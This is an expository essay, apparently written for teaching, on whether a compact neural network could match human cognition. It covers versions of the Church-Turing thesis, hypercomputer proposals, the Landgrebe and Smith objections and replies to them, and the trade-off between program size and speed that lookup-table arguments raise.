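# Can a physically realisable, compact neural network match human cognition?

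## What is being asked, and what would count as compact?

According to the physical Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can reproduce anything a physical process computes or does. A brain is a physical system, so many people conclude from this thesis that a computer could in principle think as well as a person, and that a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI systems, could do so.

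That conclusion allows for a program that is too large to store or too slow to answer within a lifetime. It also allows for a small, fast program that nobody could find among so many alternatives. The question is how much of the inference still holds when the machine must be small, run on real hardware, and come from a training process that people can carry out.

### Turing machines, neural networks and training

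In a 1936 paper, Alan Turing described a machine with an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table of rules determines which symbol the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Even a very short table is enough for a simple task such as addition. *Turing Machines*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a machine that adds two numbers, representing each number n by n + 1 ones. To add 3 and 4, it starts with four ones and five ones separated by a zero. It erases the leftmost one, changes the zero to a one, and then erases one more from the left. Eight ones remain, which represent 7.

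A function is computable if some such table produces its value for every input. The definition sets no limit on time or tape, so according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some computable functions would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. The original Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure, again with no limit on time or tape.

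A neural network is a program that takes in a list of numbers x and puts out another list. The simplest useful version computes g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b). A is a grid of numbers that mixes the inputs into intermediate values (the "hidden units"), b shifts each of those values, σ applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and C mixes the results into the output. The entries of A, b and C are the network's parameters, or weights. A network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs has 100,000 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 111,000 parameters. Large language models stack many layers of a more elaborate design and have billions of parameters or more.

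Training sets the network's parameters. The trainer collects n examples, each an input x with a desired output y, and picks a loss function ℓ that measures how far the network's answer f(x) is from y. A training program works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average loss over the examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), makes all the changes, and repeats the process many times. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next word or piece of a word.

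Mathematicians proved in 1989 that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. People often cite this theorem as a reason to think that some network must match human thought. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reply that the theorem proves the right parameters exist but does not guarantee that training on finite data will find them. They add that it covers only fixed functions, and they doubt that intelligent behaviour is one. The theorem also does not limit the number of hidden units, so it does not establish whether the network would be small.

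### What human-level means

Human-level cognition here means performing as well as a capable person across the range of tasks that people do by thinking. The range makes this standard demanding. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else falls far short of it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the range with a chess player who can also work out why the opponent has stormed off, and who later uses the episode in a novel.

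Matching performance is a different aim from copying a brain. A copy of one particular brain would have to reproduce that person's responses, including mistakes, which is a daunting physical problem. Landgrebe and Smith estimate that an exact simulation would need the starting quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and would also have to include the surroundings with which the brain keeps exchanging energy and information. Matching performance requires much less. In van Rooij and colleagues' formal set-up, each situation has a set of acceptable behaviours, and an algorithm does well if its response is in that set, however it produces the response. They allow that many algorithms unlike human cognition might qualify. However, their standard is still likeness to people, and a system could do work as good as people's without resembling them, which affects how widely their impossibility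 result applies.

The question of a compact network concerns abilities, not consciousness. The computer scientist Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, complains that discussions of thinking machines confuse two issues. One is whether we would be right to call a program conscious if it passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with it and cannot reliably tell it from a person. The other is whether anyone could write such a program. The philosopher John Searle's view, as Aaronson reports it, illustrates the difference. If Searle's best friend turned out to be controlled by a microchip instead of a brain, Searle would conclude that the friend had never been a person, though the discovery would not change the friend's abilities.

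### Four measures of compactness

"Compact" can refer to at least four quantities, and arguments about small minds in small machines often slide from one to another.

One measure of compactness is description length, the number of bits needed to write down the network's layout and the procedure that trains it. Kolmogorov complexity, the mathematical theory of shortest descriptions, does not account for time or memory, as Aaronson notes, so a program with a short description may still be slow. A second measure is the number of bits in the trained weights, which is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits that store each one. A machine needs at least that much memory to hold the finished network. A third is the rate of computation when the network runs, in FLOP/s, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers. The last two are volume and power, in litres and watts,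 which depend on the hardware as much as on the network.

An invented example with round numbers shows how far these can diverge. A training script of a thousand lines, about 50 kilobytes of text, defines and trains a language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters. The finished model produces 20 word-pieces a second and uses every parameter once per word-piece. It runs on chips that each hold 100 gigabytes and draw one kilowatt.

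| Measure | Amount in the example | Where the amount comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Design and learning rule | 400,000 bits | 50,000 characters of 8 bits |
| Trained weights | 16 trillion bits (2 terabytes) | a trillion parameters of 16 bits |
| Operations when running | 40 trillion FLOP/s | one multiplication and one addition per parameter, 20 times a second |
| Power and volume | 20 kilowatts, roughly one server cabinet | 20 chips to hold the weights |

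The weights are 40 million times as long as the script. The extra bits come from the training data and the random numbers used to start training. Anyone who had the script, the data and the same random numbers could in principle regenerate the weights, but the script alone would not be enough, because it contains nothing the system learned from the data. The short script therefore makes the learner compact, but not the trained model.

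Storage and computation can also vary independently. Some large networks use only a fraction of their parameters to process each word-piece. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, it would need 4 trillion FLOP/s instead of 40 trillion, but its weights would still fill 2 terabytes. A small network can do a great deal of computation with very few stored bits by writing out thousands of intermediate steps before it answers.

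Whether a network is compact also depends on what counts as part of the system. A small network with access to a search engine can answer questions whose answers its weights do not contain, but the system is no longer small if the search engine is included. The same problem arises with people. Aaronson wonders whether pencil and paper are a legitimate aid when measuring the power of the human intellect, given that a computer would not be. A fair comparison has to give both sides similar aids or count the aids on both sides.

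### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the inference from physics to a small thinking machine comes apart into five claims:

1. The brain is a physical system whose behaviour is computable.
2. So some program matches human cognition.
3. Some such program runs in feasible time and memory.
4. One of these programs is a neural network small enough to count as compact.
5. A feasible training process can find it.

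Each step from 2 onward narrows the same set of programs and requires that some remain. A step can therefore hold while the next one fails. Training a compact network that matched people in every area of cognition would establish steps 2 to 5 together. That would not depend on step 1, because a program can match human performance without doing what the brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith attack the first two steps. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) rests on the premises that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside a computer. In the later paper they call the physical thesis a conjecture without support in modern physics. They also locate intelligence in the whole organism and its natural and social environment. If they are right about this, step 2 could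 fail even if step 1 holds, because a program that reproduced only the brain might leave out something that human performance depends on.

Their position is narrower than their titles suggest. They accept that the brain is wholly physical, and they do not claim that its dynamics would be uncomputable once known. But they deny that anyone can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions. If that is the whole objection, the program in step 2 may well exist, and the difficulty is in obtaining it, which is closer to step 5. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes the related criticism that the book's argument establishes a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one.

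Step 2 is easy to satisfy if resources do not matter. Aaronson generously supposes that two people would exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one was satisfied that the other was conscious. A table listing every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable next reply for each, is finite, so there exists a program that converses as well as a person by looking up its replies. The table would be far too large for the observable universe, so it does not help establish step 3. A defender of human uniqueness could say that no program can converse this well with far fewer resources than the table needs. Aaronson finds no compelling evidence for that view, and he thinks there would be little hope of proving it with present mathematics even if it were true.

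Moving from step 3 to step 4 shifts the question from how fast resource needs grow to how large they are. Complexity theorists usually call a problem tractable if the time and memory needed to solve it grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, n. A program whose running time grew as n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ would be tractable by this definition but useless in practice. A program that runs comfortably in a data centre may be feasible yet compact only in the length of its script.

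Critics of digital hardware challenge the two middle steps, 3 and 4. The philosopher Paul Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, argues that real information processing depends on energy, and that energy depends on the material that does the processing. He is arguing against medium independence, the idea that different materials can carry out the same process so long as they keep its organisation. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* argues that digital computing, which works in much the same way on any material, is inherently less efficient than processing that depends on the specifics of its material. Neither argument counts against the existence of a program, and how much they weaken steps 3 and 4 depends on how much more energy digital hardware needs. Both steps could hold if it needed ten times the brain's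 energy for the same work, but they would be much harder to defend if it needed ten billion times as much.

A compact network could exist even if we had no practical way to find it. A 256-bit encryption key fits on one line of text, but trying keys one by one would take far too long to find it. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that human-level programs might likewise be efficient to run but take an exponential amount of computation to find.

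Van Rooij and colleagues go further and claim to prove that learning such a program from data is intractable. They grant that cognition is computation, that a suitable algorithm exists, and even that it runs in polynomial time. They then imagine an engineer with perfect data and any learning method, who must find a program of at most K bits that does noticeably better than chance at behaving as people do. They argue that, for every possible method, the resources needed become astronomical as situations become more complex. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) contests the proof. K is the memory the engineer has available, and the engineer can buy more. If the theorem stands, it would therefore count against training very large networks as much as compact ones.

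## Does the physical Church-Turing thesis show that a program for human cognition exists?

The first two of the five steps are that the brain's behaviour is computable and that some program therefore matches human cognition. People often cite the Church-Turing thesis to support both. However, that name now covers several claims, and the oldest is not about brains.

### From human clerks to physical systems

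In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated by rote, and the original Church-Turing thesis concerns an idealised clerk who does this with unlimited time and paper. Copeland and Shagrir, in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, list the limits that Turing assumed. The clerk has a finite number of states of mind, and each move depends only on the current state and the symbols in view. At each step, the clerk can see only a limited number of squares of the paper, shift attention only a limited distance, and change at most one symbol. A Turing machine can imitate every step such a clerk takes, so it can calculate whatever the clerk can.

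The original thesis therefore covers people only while they follow a fixed procedure. Someone who invents a proof or calms an angry friend may also be following such a procedure without knowing it, but the thesis does not establish that.

The logician Robin Gandy asked whether the same limit holds for machines. A machine can change many parts at once, so Turing's assumption of one symbol per step does not carry over. Gandy replaced the clerk's limits with physical ones. As Nayebi (2012), in *Practical Intractability*, explains, he assumed that a machine's parts have some smallest size and that no influence travels between them faster than light. He turned these ideas into four principles:

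1. The machine has a set of possible states and a rule that takes each state to the next.
2. Each state has a limited depth of parts within parts.
3. Parts of limited size fit together in only one way to make up the state.
4. Each part of the next state depends only on a limited neighbourhood in the present one.

Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a device obeying all four of his principles can compute. His proof applies to discrete, deterministic machines. A brain is noisy and its voltages vary continuously, so the proof does not show whether a Turing machine can compute everything a brain can.

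In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite system that could physically exist, whether or not that system computes anything. An ordinary Turing machine cannot do this, because it handles discrete symbols and a continuously varying quantity can take values that no program can write out exactly. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, whose parts can be in combinations of states, to serve as the simulator. An ordinary Turing machine is a candidate again if the simulation only has to be accurate to a chosen degree.

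The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini later separated "modest" from "bold" versions of the physical thesis, and Copeland and Shagrir add a "super-bold" one.

| Version | Claim | Does it cover the brain? |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | A Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes. | Only if the brain is a computing system |
| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. | Yes, whether or not the brain computes |
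| Super-bold | A Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of any physical system's behaviour to any chosen accuracy. | Yes, including every question about what the brain would eventually do |

The super-bold version implies the bold one, which implies the modest one. Turing machines illustrate the difference between the bold and super-bold versions. One Turing machine can reproduce each step of another, which is all that the bold version requires. But Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every machine and every input, whether the machine will eventually stop. Some questions about physical systems are also unanswerable in general. A program that matched a person would only have to respond as well as the person does, so the bold version is enough for the argument about cognition.

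Copeland and Shagrir say that nobody knows whether any of the three versions is true. They find "not a shred of evidence" that even the super-bold version fails in the actual universe, but they think asserting it would be premature. Their counterexamples are theoretical. In 1981, for example, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a standard equation could start from a computable state and develop in an uncomputable way, but nobody knows whether such a starting state is physically possible. Piccinini adds that different authors' bold versions are often logically independent. The physical thesis has no agreed content, whereas the definitions of computability that mathematicians gave in 1936 all picked out the same functions.

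Unlike these versions, the extended Church-Turing thesis limits time. In the form that Copeland and Shagrir quote, it holds that a Turing machine that can also toss coins can simulate any reasonable model of computation with at most a polynomial increase in time. Peter Shor's method for finding the prime factors of a large number may be a counterexample, because it takes polynomial time on a quantum computer and the best method known for ordinary computers is much slower. Some computer scientists reply that a quantum computer is not a physically reasonable model. Either way, quantum computing challenges only the claim about speed, because an ordinary computer can still simulate a quantum one given enough time. If brains relied on quantum computation of this kind, an ordinary program might need exponentially longer to match them.

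### From a physical brain to a program

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives a physical argument for the thesis. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs every physical system. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. A Turing machine can therefore compute anything that a physical system computes as it develops naturally. Fox acknowledges that physicists do not yet know all the laws of nature, so the argument depends on current physics being correct.

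To get from there to a program for human cognition takes three premises:

1. The brain, with whatever parts of the body it needs, is a finite physical system.
2. A Turing machine, with a source of random numbers if necessary, can simulate any finite physical system to any chosen accuracy.
3. At some finite accuracy, the simulated brain would respond to new inputs as capably as a person does.

If all three are true, some program matches human cognition.

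Few participants in this debate reject premise 1, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is wholly physical. Physics also offers a reason to think that the brain is finite in the relevant sense. In *Why I Am Not a Super Turing Machine*, Lokhorst (2000) cites a limit that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived in 1981. A sphere of radius R metres that contains M kilograms can hold at most kMR bits, where k is about 2.58 × 10⁴³. For a 1.4-kilogram brain, treated as a sphere with a radius of 7 centimetres, the limit is about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. The derivation comes from the physics of black holes, and there is still no complete theory of quantum gravity to confirm it.

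Premise 2 adds random numbers to the bold thesis because quantum events appear to be random, and an endless random sequence is uncomputable. Randomness does not give brains any useful advantage over machines. Nayebi cites a theorem that a machine with a random element can compute only what a deterministic machine can, provided that the probabilities are computable.

Premise 3 needs separate support. The simulation only has to go on behaving like some competent person, so it can depart from the brain it copies. It may soon do so if it starts slightly wrong, because small errors grow quickly in many physical systems. But if the thermal noise in a person's neurons had been slightly different this morning, that person might also have said different things today and been no less capable.

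Another argument for the same conclusion does not need the physical thesis. Lokhorst thinks a person need be no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no extra tape. He quotes Marvin Minsky's 1967 observation that one could in principle build a very simple kind of machine that behaved exactly like a particular man for his whole life, whatever happened to him. This requires only that a lifetime contain a finite number of distinguishable inputs and responses. Like the table of all conversations, the argument shows only that a program exists, however large that program might be.

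### Proposed exceptions

A hypercomputer is a device that computes something no Turing machine can. If brains were hypercomputers, the bold thesis would be false.

Nayebi tests proposed designs against Piccinini's condition that a physical process counts as computing a function only if a limited observer, such as a human, can use it to get the values they want. The observer must be able to choose the input, read the output and repeat the process. The function must be defined independently of the process, and somebody must be able to build the device and rely on it. No program generates a stream of random digits, but the stream fails this test because nobody can use it to look up the answer to a chosen question.

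The most developed proposal uses general relativity. Some solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, allow a computer to run for ever while an observer receives all its results in a finite time. The computer follows a path γ that lasts for ever by its own clock (∫ᵧ ds = ∞), yet signals from every point on γ can reach a single event q. The observer arrives at q after, say, an hour by her own watch.

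Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, describe how an observer could use a slowly rotating black hole to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops. A computer orbits outside the black hole and runs the program, while the observer falls in on a course that misses the ring-shaped singularity. If the program ever stops, the computer sends a signal, which reaches the observer before she crosses a boundary inside the black hole called the inner horizon. If no signal has arrived by then, she can conclude that the program runs forever.

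Wüthrich (2014) notes in *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* that a relativistic computer needs unlimited memory and energy and must never break down. The observer has no local sign that she is crossing the horizon. Radiation from outside also reaches her with ever greater energy and will kill her unless its sources fade quickly enough. Copeland and Shagrir nevertheless think that relativistic machines are closer to being physically realistic than other hypercomputers.

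Even a working version of the black-hole computer would give no reason to think that brains can compute more than Turing machines, because the extra power comes from the black hole and the observer has an ordinary brain. Etesi and Németi state the thesis that the human brain realises only Turing-computable functions, and do not argue against it.

Hava Siegelmann's proposal is closer to the brain because it concerns neural networks. She showed in the 1990s that networks whose weights are arbitrary real numbers can do more than any Turing machine. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a single weight can hold an infinite list of answers. If the nth binary digit of a weight is 1 when program number n eventually stops and 0 when it does not, a network can solve the halting problem by reading the digits, but only because the weight already contains the answers. If the weights are ratios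 of whole numbers, the network can do no more than a Turing machine.

To read the hundredth binary digit of a weight, a network has to distinguish values that differ by about one part in 10³⁰. Lokhorst points out that brains contain thermal noise, effects of radioactivity and unreliable neurons. He cites a theorem by Wolfgang Maass and Eduardo Sontag (1999) that networks with common kinds of noise are no more powerful than noisy finite automata, and cannot recognise some patterns that a noiseless finite automaton can. Maass emphasises how little anyone knows about how real brains process information, so the theorem may not describe them closely. But it covers a wide range of noise, and a defender of Siegelmann's proposal would have to explain why it does not apply to neurons.

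Lokhorst also objects that human DNA holds a finite amount of information, so it cannot specify a weight with infinitely many arbitrary digits. If brains contained such weights, the digits would have to come from physics or chemistry in general, and it would be odd if the human brain were the only thing in nature that used them. Siegelmann's mathematics therefore shows what an ideal network could do, but gives no reason to think that brains do it.

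In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose argued from mathematics that no program can reproduce human thought, developing an earlier argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent system of formal rules, F, that is strong enough for arithmetic, one can write down a true statement, G, that F cannot prove. Penrose argues that a mathematician can see that G is true, so F does not capture everything the mathematician can do. He applies the same reasoning to every program and concludes that the brain must use some uncomputable physical process. He suggests that the unfinished theory of quantum gravity would describe this process.

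The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. She can prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and a system such as F can usually prove that too. To assert G outright, she has to know that F is consistent. If F described all of her reasoning, it would be immensely complicated, and she might have no way to check whether it is consistent. She also makes mistakes, so the rules that describe her may be inconsistent.

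Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, holds that only a logical or mathematical proof could show some part of cognition to be uncomputable. Computer scientists accept Turing's proof about the halting problem, but no such argument about the mind has won similar acceptance. If the disputed step in Penrose's argument were sound, the argument would be a reason to think that brains can do things that no Turing machine can. Even then, Minsky's point would apply to the finite amount that a mathematician says and writes in a lifetime.

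### Landgrebe and Smith's objections to simulation

Landgrebe and Smith do not think that brains are hypercomputers, but their October 2026 paper raises three other objections to the inference from physics. They reconstruct the inference in three steps. First, the brain is a finite physical system. Second, if it is treated as a closed quantum system, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) describes how it changes over a time t, where H represents the energies and interactions of all its parts and ħ is a constant of nature. Third, a universal quantum computer can simulate that change to any accuracy.

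One objection is that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. Those who raise it add that modern physics has only very incomplete models of nature, and that with small exceptions these fit artificial or highly idealised settings. Copeland and Shagrir agree that nobody has established the physical thesis. The objection therefore works against anyone who treats premise 2 as proven, but it gives no positive reason to think the premise is false.

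Landgrebe and Smith also object that nobody could obtain H or the starting state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles and their surroundings. They accept that partial models exist, such as language models that produce mostly correct syntax, but deny that anyone can model the brain's behaviour as a whole. These limits are a serious obstacle to copying a brain particle by particle, but they do not count against the program's existence. Matching human performance does not require such a copy. A pocket calculator, for example, does sums as well as an accountant without simulating the accountant's neurons.

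Their remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one of the many trajectories the brain might have followed, and could not predict an open environment. That is true of a simulation that plays out a fixed history, including the surroundings. But a simulated brain that received new inputs from the world would respond to an unexpected question just as the original brain would have. It would not need a predictive model of the whole environment to match the person, because the person does not have one either.

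### Can a program learn from a past that does not repeat?

Landgrebe and Smith's more general argument is about learning from data, and it rests on the idea of ergodicity. Suppose that a quantity X varies over time. One can average it over a long stretch of one history, or average it across all the histories that might have occurred. The process is ergodic for that quantity if the two averages agree in the long run:

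lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

Here E[X] is the average across possible histories. The process is non-ergodic if the average over time never settles, or if there is a positive probability that it settles on a value other than E[X]. What an observer sees then depends on how that particular history began and what has happened since.

They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor across players is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original amount, a loss of about 5% a round. Over 100 rounds, the expected value of a $100 stake rises to about $13,000 because a few very lucky players win very large amounts, while a player who wins exactly half the rounds ends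 with about 50 cents.

The usual guarantees in machine learning depend on future cases coming from the same probability distribution as the training examples. If they do, the average loss that training lowers is a good guide to future performance. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are both complex, non-ergodic systems, so the distribution in use will always differ from the one in training. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample human intelligence, and that low error in training and testing guarantees nothing about future performance.

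The conclusion about guarantees is sound when the distribution changes arbitrarily. But a model without a guarantee may still succeed, and non-ergodicity alone does not prevent learning. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a program that watched a few hundred rounds could work out both factors and their probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and say that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems.

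The argument must therefore rest on the complexity of those systems, because non-ergodicity by definition does not rule out learning. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average across both possibilities is 50%, but the share of heads in any single history settles at 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. But a learner can tell which coin it is after about twenty tosses, and will then predict well. To show that learning must fail, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the human world lacks any regularities stable enough to learn, including regularities in how it changes.

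People are evidence that it does not lack them. Each person has only one past to learn from, and the world keeps changing, yet people manage tolerably well. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they add, "That is what we call intelligence." Since they also hold that the brain is wholly physical, they accept that a physical system can have this ability without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings. They still deny that people could give a computer the ability, because they think a computer needs such a model and that nobody can supply it.

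Rapaport disputes that need in his 2023 reply to their book, which already relied on non-ergodicity. He distinguishes simulation, where one system computes the same function as another by any method, from emulation, where it also uses the same method in detail. He thinks that artificial intelligence needs only simulation, and that even this may be imperfect, because human abilities cover a range and a machine only has to fall within it. Self-driving cars, for example, should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers, and do not need a mathematical proof of safety.

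Rapaport also argues that incomplete models may be an advantage. A creature that tried to take in everything around it would have too much information to act on. People leave out most of the detail and accept some mistakes, and a machine could do the same. He also notes that the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable derives a contradiction from assuming that a solution exists. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof that better methods are impossible, though they cite eminent physicists who doubted that any would be found.

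Rapaport's reply rebuts the claim of impossibility, but it does not show that a good enough partial model exists. Showing that requires either the finite-machine argument or building such a model. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on continually renewed tests that developers keep out of the training data, a prediction that experiments can test. However, they acknowledge that current models already achieve measurable, though lower, scores on tests designed to stay out of training data. They also say that flaws in particular benchmarks do not prove their thesis.

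### A program of unlimited size

If the bold thesis and the other two premises are true, a program that matches human cognition exists, but the argument places no useful limit on its size or speed. Fox's argument involves simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer. Doing this directly requires storing one number for every combination of the particles' states. For 300 particles with two states each, that is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the brain has something like 10²⁶ particles.

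Much more efficient methods may exist, and thinking may not depend on detail at that level, but the physical thesis implies neither. Etesi and Németi observe that if the universe has only a finite future, there will not be enough time to compute most Turing-computable functions. A program for human cognition could also need more time than the universe has, and this would be consistent with every version of the thesis except the extended one. The extended version limits how much slower the program may be than the physical computation it simulates. This also limits the memory it needs while running, because a Turing machine can use at most one new square of tape per step. But both limits are only polynomial, so the program could still be far too large and slow to use.

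## How do a program's size and its running time trade off?

A program can often run faster if it stores more, or be smaller if it has more time. A program could multiply any two ten-digit numbers in a single step by storing the product of every pair, which would take about 10²⁰ entries. The method children learn at school needs only the 100 products of single digits, but it takes about 100 small multiplications and some additions. A simpler program could do without the times table and add one number to itself up to ten billion times.

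The same trade-off applies to programs that match human cognition. Such a program can be very fast if its size is unlimited, or very short if its running time is unlimited.

### Storing every reply

The fastest and largest program is the look-up table, which stores a response to every possible input. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* traces the idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who pointed out in 1956 that a machine using such a table would satisfy Turing's test without doing anything we would ordinarily call thinking. Minsky's argument about a finite lifetime implies that a table for a whole life exists even if brains use some uncomputable process. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) treats the table as a way to gain speed by using more memory, much as a person who has memorised a value does not have to work it out.

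In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. His best-known example is a machine that uses a table to store a sensible reply to everything a judge might type in a conversation of up to an hour. The replies are those that Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would have given, and *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) calls it the Aunt Bertha machine. It would pass any test of that length, but it only relays Aunt Bertha's intelligence, as a teletype does. Block still thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent merely because their psychology used different mechanisms from ours.

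The number of entries in such a table depends only on what the judge might type, because the table fixes its own replies. Suppose the judge types 1,500 characters, which would take about a minute and a half to say aloud. English is so predictable that each new character adds only about one bit of information, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely continuations. The table would therefore have to store about 2¹⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁵¹, inputs. Aaronson cites a cosmological upper limit of roughly 10¹²² bits for any observable process, so the table would need more than 10³²⁹ times as many entries as there are bits available.

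Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, turned the calculation round and asked how long a test a table of a given size could pass. The number of entries doubles with each bit of conversation, so a table of N bits lasts for

T = log₂ N / β

seconds, where β is the rate at which speech conveys information. At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, β is 16.7 bits per second. For most of his estimates, Shieber generously assumed that a machine could store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across.

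| Where the table is stored | Longest test it can pass |
|---|---|
| A sphere 6.9 billion light years in radius, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| A sphere with ten times that radius | 37.2 seconds |
| The largest sphere that light can cross from centre to edge during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| A sphere the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
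| A sphere one mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The third row accounts for the time a signal takes to arrive from the far parts of the store. A stricter storage limit, based on a sphere's surface area instead of its volume, reduces that figure to about 18 seconds.

The weights of the trillion-parameter model described earlier hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By the same formula, a table of that size with one bit per entry would cover the judge's first 44 characters. A model of that size may have memorised many passages of its training text, but if it can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject the judge chooses, it must be computing most of its replies.

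A machine might also pass a single test by luck, so Shieber (2007) considers repeated tests. If a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations, the probability that it handles more than three quarters of k randomly chosen conversations is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Passing a long enough series of tests therefore shows that the machine has a general ability, and physics rules out a complete table as the source of that ability. Shieber concludes that Block's example does not defeat the Turing test in practice, though he leaves open whether some other argument might.

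Shieber's result does not rule out the many possible machines that are neither tables nor minds. Block discusses a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, only 200 lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for key words such as "father" and replied with a stock question about them. It fooled people in short conversations, but rarely for long once they tried to explore what it could do. At the other extreme, a program could be 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller than the table for a 1,500-character conversation and still not fit in the universe. To rule out rote recitation, Pruss (2024) proposes that the machine in a Turing test should have a memory within a factor of ten of a person's. Turing guessed that 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, would be enough, because he thought that higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of the brain's memory.

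### Why the table shifts the argument to resources

Aaronson argues that because the lookup table exists, computability theory alone cannot show that machines will fail the Turing test. Critics who expect machines to fail must instead claim that every program that passes needs running time, memory or code length that grows exponentially with the length of the test.

One way to support such a claim would be to find people efficiently doing what programs cannot. Computer scientists know many problems that seem to need exponential time, including the NP-complete problems, such as large Sudoku puzzles. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a quick general method for finding them. If people could solve these problems quickly, that would be excellent evidence that no efficient program could match us. Aaronson sees no reason to think that people can. People are also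 worse than computers at finding the prime factors of a large number, another problem whose answers are quick to check.

Aaronson considers two ways in which people might still be hard to simulate. Painting or writing poetry might be hard for reasons unrelated to these mathematical problems. In that case no efficient program could even recognise great poetry, because if one could, writing it would be another problem with quickly checkable answers. Or people might be unusually good at the special cases of these problems that have some higher-level pattern. For example, 1,001 pigeons cannot each have a separate hole if there are only 1,000 holes. A person sees why at once, while the standard logic solvers of 2011 tried one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. But a better program could look for the pattern too. Aaronson says that anyone who relies on this argument has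 to explain what higher-level patterns are and why no efficient program could detect them.

Nobody has proved that an efficient program exists either. "Efficient" here means that about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses could run it.

### Small machines that can run any program

A universal Turing machine is at the other extreme, with almost no content of its own. It takes a description of any other Turing machine as part of its input and carries out that machine's steps. In 1962 Marvin Minsky described one with seven states and four symbols, which has at most 28 rules. Each rule needs two bits for the symbol to write, one for the direction of movement and three for the next state, so 168 bits are enough for all the rules. With unlimited time and tape, this machine could run any program for human cognition that exists.

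The 168 bits do not include that program, which has to be on the tape. A different universal machine would not help much either. If K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes machine U produce x, then for any two universal machines U and V,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c is the length of a translator between them and does not depend on x. A large program thus stays large on every universal machine, apart from this fixed allowance.

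Small universal machines also take longer. For decades, the smallest ones were known only to be at most exponentially slower than the machines they simulated. Damien Woods and Turlough Neary showed in 2006 that the slowdown is only polynomial, though that can still be too slow in practice.

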